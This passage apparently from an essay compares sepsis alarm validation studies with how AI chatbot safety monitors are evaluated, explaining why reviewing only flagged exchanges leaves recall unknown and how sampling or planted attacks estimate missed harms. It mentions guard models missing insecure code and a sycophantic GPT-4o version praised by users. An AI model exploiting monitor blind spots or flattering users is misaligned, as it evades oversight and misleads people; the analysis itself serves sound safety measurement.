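The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a threshold copied between them would have worked badly. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a recall of 60% on the remaining cases is only about 42% of the total there.

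Two other studies ran the new version without showing its scores to clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on about 250,000 visits to their own Boston-area hospitals and tested it on 198,494 later visits. Depending on which of three official definitions they used, 2,366 to 5,832 of the later visits involved sepsis, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model at another Boston-area hospital group without training it on local data.

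| Study | Version | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | Second, adjusted to each site | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, no local training | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It stays low even for the better model because few patients have sepsis, and each hospital can trade it against recall by moving the threshold. (The row for Dutta and colleagues uses the definition on which they trained the model.)

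The AUROC in the table depends on each patient's highest score, which overstates the performance of an alarm that updates every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the scores hour by hour instead, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were correct. Many hospitals mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off. With an eight-hour mute, the AUROC was 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

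### Misses that nobody labels

The sepsis studies could estimate recall because they applied the same criteria to every patient's record, flagged or not. But under the consensus definition as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered antibiotics and a culture to look for infection. If the model and the clinicians both miss a case, the study counts it as a true negative. Alerts can also distort the labels, since a clinician who sees one may order the tests that lead to the patient being counted as a sepsis case. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small.

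Most chatbot developers have much less to go on, because people typically review only what a monitor flags. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 exchanges and flags 1,000, and reviewers find that 800 of these are harmful. Its precision is 80%. Its recall is

$$\frac{800}{800+M},$$

where M is the number of harmful exchanges among the 99,000 that nobody read. If M is 200, recall is 80%. If M is 7,200, recall is 10%. The reviewers would see exactly the same 1,000 exchanges in both cases, and reviewing them more carefully would not help.

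In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) evaluated the first version of Epic's model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model gave an alert in 7,183 visits, of which 2,253 involved sepsis, so its precision was 31%. It gave no alert in another 3,180 visits with sepsis, so its recall was 41%. When the researchers required the alert to fall within a six-hour window, recall was 14.7%.

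A developer can estimate M, the number of harmful exchanges the monitor missed, by reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges. If the developer reads 1,000 of the 99,000 and all are harmless, M is at most about 300 at 95% confidence, and recall is at least 73%. Rarer harm requires a larger sample, just as it does in testing before release. If the monitor flagged only ten exchanges and eight were harmful, showing that recall is at least 80% would require reading about 63,000 unflagged exchanges and finding no harmful ones.

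Reading the exchanges that scored just below the threshold takes less work, but it finds only the near misses. In the MOOD experiments, guard models caught none of the insecure code, so a review of flagged conversations would never have revealed this weakness. User complaints also miss failures, because somebody who wanted help with a cyberattack and got it has no reason to complain, and many people gave the flattering version of GPT-4o a thumbs-up.

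Another option is to plant known attacks among ordinary traffic, but the recall measured this way holds only for attacks like the planted ones.

Labels can also arrive late, or change because the alarm worked. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* notes that outcomes such as death or a second cancer take a long time to appear, so hospitals are slower to discover that a model has got worse. It suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a proxy, such as survival to five days instead of thirty. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes alerts that lead to treatment which prevents the predicted illness. The prediction then looks like a false alarm, so the alarm's measured accuracy falls as it becomes more effective. Hospitals could get clean labels by withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients, but those patients might come to harm.

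The same gap affects retraining. If a developer labels only flagged exchanges and trains the next monitor on them, the harms that the old monitor missed lie outside the support of the new training data.
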